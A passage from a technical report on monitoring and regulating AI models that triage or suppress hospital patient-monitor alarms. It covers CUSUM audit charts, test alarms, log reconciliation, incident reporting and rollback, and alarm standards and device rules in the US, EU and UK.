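The score can also exceed the limit by chance while the true rate is still 0.5%. A higher limit makes this rarer but delays detection of a real problem.

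| Limit | Average time to detect a rate of 2% | Average time between false warnings at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 alarms (4 days) | 3,500 alarms (10 weeks) |
| 5 | 350 alarms (7 days) | 28,000 alarms (18 months) |

A limit of 3 seems reasonable for one chart, since finding a dangerous fault three days sooner is worth an investigation every ten weeks. But a hospital with separate charts for 20 wards would get a false warning every three or four days if each ward had its own 50 reviews. Staff who investigate that many false warnings may develop alarm fatigue toward the charts as well.

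Labelling errors can also produce false warnings. If reviewers wrongly label one in 200 false alarms as true, the apparent rate of true alarms doubles from 0.5% to 1%. With a limit of 3, the chart would then give a false warning about every 700 alarms, or every two weeks. The second expert therefore has to check each alarm labelled true before it enters the chart.

The fixed steps suit a simple random sample. If reviewers deliberately favour doubtful alarms, they will find more true ones even when nothing has changed. The risk-adjusted chart corrects for this by using the rate expected for each alarm. If the chart is set to detect a fourfold increase in the odds that a suppressed alarm is true, a true alarm adds 1.27 to the score in a group where 4% were expected to be true and 1.38 where 0.12% were. A false one subtracts 0.11 in the first group and only 0.004 in the second. Wittenberg (2022)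 found in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* that the mix of cases still affects how often false warnings occur, so a hospital should recheck the limit if its patients change.

The chart treats all true alarms alike. A suppressed alarm for a life-threatening rhythm should start an investigation at once, whatever the score.

Reviewers also need a way to tell whether the model or the ward has changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that judge the output of other clinical AI, recommends combining a fixed set of expert-labelled cases with fresh ones. A hospital could run the triage model on the same 500 recordings every week. If its output on any of them changes, somebody has altered the software or its settings. If its output stays the same but it makes more errors on new alarms, the patients or equipment have probably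 changed. Experts can occasionally relabel some of the old recordings to check whether their own standards have shifted.

### Test alarms and matched logs

Hospitals often fail to notice faults in alert software. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis that found that malfunctions in clinical decision support were widespread and that existing tests and monitoring were inadequate to catch them before they reached users. Small settings can stop an alert. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults related to how software recorded the route by which a patient receives a drug, including some where an alert failed to appear.

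One way to find such faults is to send synthetic alarms through the live system. A technician connects a signal generator to a monitor at an empty bed, registers a dummy patient and plays a recording of VT. The alarm should arrive on the assigned nurse's phone within seconds, at high priority and with the correct bed number. Only the phone should mark it as a test, because software that recognises a test earlier might route it differently.

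The test signal should enter as close to the sensor as possible, because a message inserted just before the phone would arrive even if the monitor, the model or the link between them had failed. The hospital also needs to test every alarm type, as the Vital Sync fault showed. It should run tests after each software update and on a schedule. If tests run every eight hours, a complete failure could go undetected for up to eight hours, or four on average.

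Synthetic alarms are poor at finding occasional losses. If the system loses 1% of alarms at random, 30 tests a day have only a 26% chance of revealing a loss on a given day. Reconciliation, which compares the alarms raised with the alarms delivered, covers every real alarm and would reveal such losses much sooner.

Suppose the bedside monitors log 2,400 alarms in a day, and the triage system records 900 as delivered, 1,380 as suppressed and 110 as deferred, leaving ten unaccounted for. Staff should investigate all ten, starting with the most urgent types. A daily count like this could have exposed the Philips fault.

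The comparison has to match individual alarms, because totals can agree by chance when the system loses one alarm and delivers another twice. It should also include the time of each step, so that an alarm delivered ten minutes late does not count as a success. The hospital should synchronise device clocks first, since they may differ by a minute or more. Even a perfect match shows only that the phone received the alarm. An acknowledgement from the nurse is better evidence that somebody saw it.

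### Tracing back from emergencies

After each cardiac arrest, unexpected death or emergency transfer, reviewers can retrieve all the patient's alarms from the previous hours, including those that the model suppressed or ranked low. The work is manageable in a single unit. The children's intensive care unit in the Philadelphia silent trial had 99 critical events in 90 days, or about one a day.

A suppressed alarm before an emergency is, by itself, weak evidence that the model made a mistake. At UCSF's historical rate of 187 audible alarms per bed per day, a patient would have about 47 in the six hours before an arrest. If a model had suppressed half of them, reviewers would find about 23 suppressed alarms before a typical arrest, most of them probably false. They need to judge whether each alarm was true and whether a prompt response could have helped. As in an audit, it helps to mix in alarms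 from similar patients who had no emergency, because reviewers who know that a patient died are more likely to see an ambiguous trace as ominous.

Tracing emergencies back to earlier alarms finds the errors most likely to have caused harm. A hospital needs random audits as well, because they also find errors that did no harm this time. If a ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarm is suppressed but a nurse happens to check the patient, the case may never appear in a list of emergencies.

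### Incident reports

Staff can also report errors that routine checks miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists incident and near-miss reports among the signals for oversight teams to follow, along with clusters of clinicians' overrides, technical support requests and software updates. It recommends scheduled reviews, for example weekly or monthly, and an extra review after any incident, system update or sudden change in performance.

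Reports are more useful when hospitals pool them, because a fault that occurs once a year in each of 50 hospitals looks like an isolated accident to each one. Since 1972, ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices. In August 2026 it added a pathway for AI errors, malfunctions and near misses (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Its engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they find. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

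ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small, and covers too many kinds of AI, to show how often alarm systems fail. But if a third of the people responsible for safety don't know whether they have seen an error, the number of reports will greatly understate the number of errors.

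People also fail to report errors they do notice. ECRI (2026) ranked poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its patient safety concerns for the year. It attributed the problem partly to overly complex reporting systems and staff who do not feel safe speaking up, as reported by TechTarget (2026). A suppressed true alarm also prompts no complaint, so a month without reports is weak evidence that a triage model is safe.

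### Responding to a warning

When a chart passes its limit or a test alarm fails to arrive, the hospital should restore the original alarms before looking for the cause. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) calls for a plan to remove an AI system safely if it starts to fail. For a triage model, this means a switch that returns every alarm to its original priority and route. Going back to the previous version of the model may not be enough. If a new type of sensor caused the failure, that version could fail in the same way.

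Restoring the alarms also carries a risk, because nurses who have become used to a quiet ward could suddenly face a much heavier load. In the earlier queueing example, doubling the low-priority alarms from 12 to 24 an hour lengthened their average wait from about two minutes to 20. If the fault clearly affects only one ward or alarm type, the hospital can restore just those alarms. Otherwise it needs extra staff until the problem is solved, and it should practise the change before it is needed in an emergency.

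Reviewers next need to find out which patients the fault affected. Cordier and colleagues mark the start of a bad period at the last point where the score was zero, which was Tuesday in the example. The model may have begun to fail earlier, so reviewers should keep working backwards from that date until the rate of true alarms returns to normal. They should start with suppressed alarms from patients who are still in the hospital, because a doctor can still act on a missed arrhythmia. Patients who have gone home may also need follow-up.

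Reviewers can then look for the cause, starting with what is quickest to check: labelling errors, then failed connections, changed settings, new equipment and new kinds of patient. Only some of these require retraining. A model retrained to cope with a faulty cable might perform worse once somebody replaces the cable.

If the model needs retraining, experts should provide the new labels, because a model trained on recorded outcomes would also learn the effects of treatment. The hospital must keep the alarms used for retraining separate from those used for monitoring, as Feng and colleagues also require in their 2022 paper. It then needs fresh calibration alarms to choose the suppression threshold, followed by new stress tests and another silent trial. A regulator may also have to approve the change. Running the old and new versions on the same recordings is especially useful because it shows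 any true alarms that the old version kept and the new one suppresses.

Some developers prefer to retrain a model continually rather than wait for a warning. In Feng and colleagues' tests on surgical patients' records, a fixed model that predicted nausea and vomiting triggered a warning during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained one stayed accurate. But retraining can delay a warning. In a simulation with a large change in risk, the median warning came 80 patients later when the model was continually retrained, because it had partly adapted but was still wrong. That delay may be acceptable for a model that predicts nausea, but a model that can silence a VT alarm should stay fixed between tested updates so that staff know which version they are monitoring.

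## What standards and regulators require

As of December 2026, neither the international alarm standard nor the medical device rules of the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom set a fixed limit on the share of true alarms a triage model may suppress. None of them specifically requires anyone to audit suppressed alarms. Most duties fall on the maker, who has to analyse the risks and tell users how the system treats alarms.

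### The alarm standard

*EN 60601-1-8:2007*, the European edition of IEC 60601-1-8, defines an "intelligent alarm system" as one that makes logical decisions from monitored information without operator intervention. A triage model fits this definition. One of the standard's examples is a system that suppresses an alarm because a related, more urgent one has just sounded.

The standard's 2006 text, which later amendments build on, requires the instructions for use to outline how such a system decides that an alarm exists, including any use of neural networks. The instructions must also explain how the system ranks alarms, changes their priority or delays them. A manufacturer can meet these requirements without giving an error rate. The standard's published rationale, *Subclause 6.2*, adds that manufacturers should evaluate and validate the algorithms, but "should" marks only a recommendation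 in IEC documents, where requirements use "shall".

The rules on delay also rely on disclosure. If an alarm takes more than five seconds on average to sound, or can take more than ten, the maker must publish figures for the delay. A maker whose model held every asystole alarm for thirty seconds could comply with this rule by stating the delay in the manual. Standards for particular devices can be stricter. For example, ANSI/AAMI EC13 sets a ten-second limit for heart monitors.

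Suppressing an alarm entirely is harder to reconcile with the standard, because every alarm condition must produce a visual signal. An intelligent system may withhold a lower-ranked alarm only when a higher-ranked one is active or recent. A model that mutes a lone ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarm but leaves a message on the screen therefore fits the rules better than one that removes both the sound and the message.

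A maker might avoid this rule by treating the model as part of the detector. The standard doesn't specify the criteria for an alarm condition, so a rhythm that the model rejected would never become one. If the rhythm was real, the error is a "false negative alarm condition", but the standard sets no limit on how often this may happen. Because the alarm log lists alarm conditions, it might also omit the rejected rhythm, and the hospital would then have no record of it to sample in an audit.

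Under the IEC's 2020 amendment, an alarm log is optional. A system that has one must record every high- and medium-priority alarm, but recording low-priority alarms is only a recommendation. A model that wrongly gave a critical alarm low priority could therefore also keep it out of the log that auditors need. The log may also discard its oldest entries when full, if the instructions explain this. A hospital that wants to audit a model should make a complete log of the model's decisions a condition of purchase.

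AAMI (2012), the US association that publishes the American edition of the standard, notes that its standards are voluntary unless a government authority adopts them. In practice, manufacturers follow them because regulators accept conformity as evidence of safety.

### Analysing the risk of a suppressed alarm

Manufacturers usually analyse risk with ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. They trace how a fault could lead to harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risk, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer writes its own criteria.

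In this method, a suppressed true alarm is one step in a sequence that ends in harm if nobody reaches the patient in time. The alarm standard's guidance, *A.1 General guidance*, gives the order in which makers should try to reduce a risk. A safer design comes first, then protective measures in the equipment, and warnings to users come last. A short analysis of an invented model that filters VT and asystole alarms might include these entries:

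| Fault | Possible harm | Control | Test of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model mistakes sustained VT for noise and silences the alarm | Death | The alarm sounds if the monitor still detects VT ten seconds later | Play recordings of sustained VT with added noise |
| The model gives a true asystole alarm low priority | Death or brain damage | A fixed rule keeps every asystole alarm at high priority | Play asystole recordings that the model scores as false |
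| The model crashes | Death | All alarms go to staff at their original priority, along with a technical alarm | Stop the model during a series of test alarms |

The maker then has to quantify the risk. The 12 life-threatening VT episodes that UCSF recorded in 31 days correspond to about 141 a year. Suppose the model silences 4% of them, or 5.7 a year, and in a quarter of those cases no other alarm or person alerts staff in time. The result is 1.4 cases of serious harm a year. If the ten-second rule catches nine in ten of the silenced episodes, 0.14 cases a year remain, or about one every seven years.

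The way the maker expresses this risk affects whether it seems acceptable. One case in seven years is one in about 320,000 VT alarms, which a maker could reasonably put in its lowest probability category. But if 200 hospitals of the same size used the model, there would be 28 cases a year.

The analysis also determines each alarm's priority. In the 2006 text, an alarm has high priority if ignoring its cause could lead to death or irreversible injury immediately or soon. But the rationale for Subclause 6.1.2 recommends the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows, to keep high-priority alarms rare. A maker could follow both by giving sustained VT high priority and a brief run of VT low priority. The remaining risk would then depend on how often the model confuses the two.

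### When alarm software is a medical device in the United States

In 2016, the US Congress excluded decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one criterion is that the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system".

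FDA published its current interpretation, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 6 and reissued it on January 29. The guidance, as quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describes signal acquisition systems as ones that use "continuous, near-continuous, or otherwise streaming measurement". A bedside ECG monitor measures this way, so software that analyses its waveforms to rank alarms is a medical device.

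Deterioration scores are less clear-cut. Under the guidance, separate readings, such as routine vital signs taken at different visits, generally don't form a pattern by themselves. A score that uses only such readings could meet this criterion, but a clinician must also be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. According to National Law Review, FDA considers the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when judging this. Clinicians have little time for review when a score summons a rapid response team, and a nurse has no recommendation to review when a model silences an alarm.

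### Evidence, updates and monitoring

Most makers of moderate-risk devices seek 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that the new device has the same intended use as one already on the market and is at least as safe and effective. A model that silences alarms may be hard to compare with a monitor that sounds them all, because silencing adds a new way to miss an emergency. If no suitable comparison exists, the maker can ask FDA to classify the device as a new type through the De Novo route, and FDA then sets specific requirements for it.

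On January 7, 2026, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The law still requires clearance, but manufacturers now have less official advice on how to test their software.

A hospital reviewing the evidence for a cleared model should check the number of true alarms in the test as well as the sensitivity, because a sensitivity estimated from few alarms is imprecise. The physics-informed network missed 6 of 137 true alarms on VTaC, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 9% for the share missed. The hospital also needs to know how many of those true alarms were life-threatening.

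An update that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new clearance. Section 515C of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the maker agree on changes with FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, FDA asks that the plan describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

For example, a maker could plan to retrain a VT filter each year on recordings from new brands of monitor. The plan might allow a release only if the new version retains at least as many life-threatening alarms as the previous one on a fixed test set, and the lower confidence limit on its sensitivity stays above a stated minimum. The maker proposes this minimum and FDA reviews it, so two cleared models could have different minimums. If the new version fails, hospitals keep the old one. Filtering asystole alarms as well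 would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance encouraging makers of AI-enabled devices to plan how they would monitor performance after release, but the draft is not binding. Under the mandatory reporting rules, makers have to report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the maker, and such injuries to the maker, within ten working days.

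These duties start only when somebody suspects a connection, so a hospital that never audits its model may never find anything to report.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that monitors vital signs in class IIb, the second-highest risk class, if changes in those signs could mean immediate danger to the patient. A VT filter would almost certainly be in this class. Before the maker can sell it, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the evidence. The maker must reduce risks as far as possible, keep collecting data on the device in use, and report any death linked to the device within ten days of learning of the death.

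The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Makers will have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it record events automatically. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Hospitals will have to assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. The logging duty could close some gaps in the alarm standard if makers record each suppressed alarm as an event.

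These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review. A table in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* shows that it delayed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, the high-risk duties apply to such systems only if their design later changes significantly. A triage model sold before August 2028 could therefore remain exempt from them for years, although the Medical Device Regulation would still apply.

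Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates triage models under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, whose rules on surveillance after sale became stricter in June 2025. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the device rules, is considering changes. In a call for evidence that drew 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient (HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)).

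The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations to the MHRA and the government on September 10. They include a staged rollout of new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The recommendations create no duties by themselves, and the government said it would respond separately.

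### Fixed limits or the maker's own analysis

Without a fixed limit, two makers with equally good models can reach opposite conclusions about safety because they chose different risk categories. A common limit would let hospitals compare products and give regulators a clear reason to reject a weak one. It would be especially useful for wrongly suppressed alarms, which staff seldom notice.

This field already has numerical limits, such as those in EC13 and FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters. But Martin and colleagues consider the oximeter criteria too lenient. When a regulator sets a lenient limit, manufacturers have less reason to do better.

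A single limit would also suit some alarms badly. A strict limit that counted every lost true alarm would force models to keep many alarms for brief runs of VT that need no treatment, so much of the noise would remain. A limit on unsafe-suppression risk could be worse, because where true alarms are rare, as with bradycardia at UCSF, a model could meet the limit while silencing every true alarm.

AAMI acknowledges that a standard is "a static document applied to a dynamic technology". Revisions are slow. BSI, the British standards body, says a merged draft of the next edition of IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, is not expected until 2029. A manufacturer can account for a new sensor or a new group of patients much sooner in its own analysis.

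These objections are strong against a single limit for all true alarms, but weaker against a limit for the few rhythms that kill within minutes. Nearly everyone would agree that a nurse should hear alarms for those rhythms, and the limit would not force models to keep alarms for harmless ones. For other alarms, makers could report true-alarm loss with a confidence interval in a common format. *A.1 General guidance* already argues for standard reporting of both missed and false alarms. Regulators could also require hospitals to log suppressed alarms and review a random sample.

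AAMI expects a committee that sets a minimum performance standard to supply a test for it and document its reasons. A test for lethal rhythms would need a shared set of expert-labelled recordings that manufacturers could not use for training. To test a 1% limit on lost life-threatening VT alarms, the set would need at least 299 such alarms. At UCSF's rate, ten hospitals of its size would record that many in under three months, but experts would have to review about 96,000 VT alarms to find them. At one minute per alarm, this would take a single reviewer about 1,600 hours.
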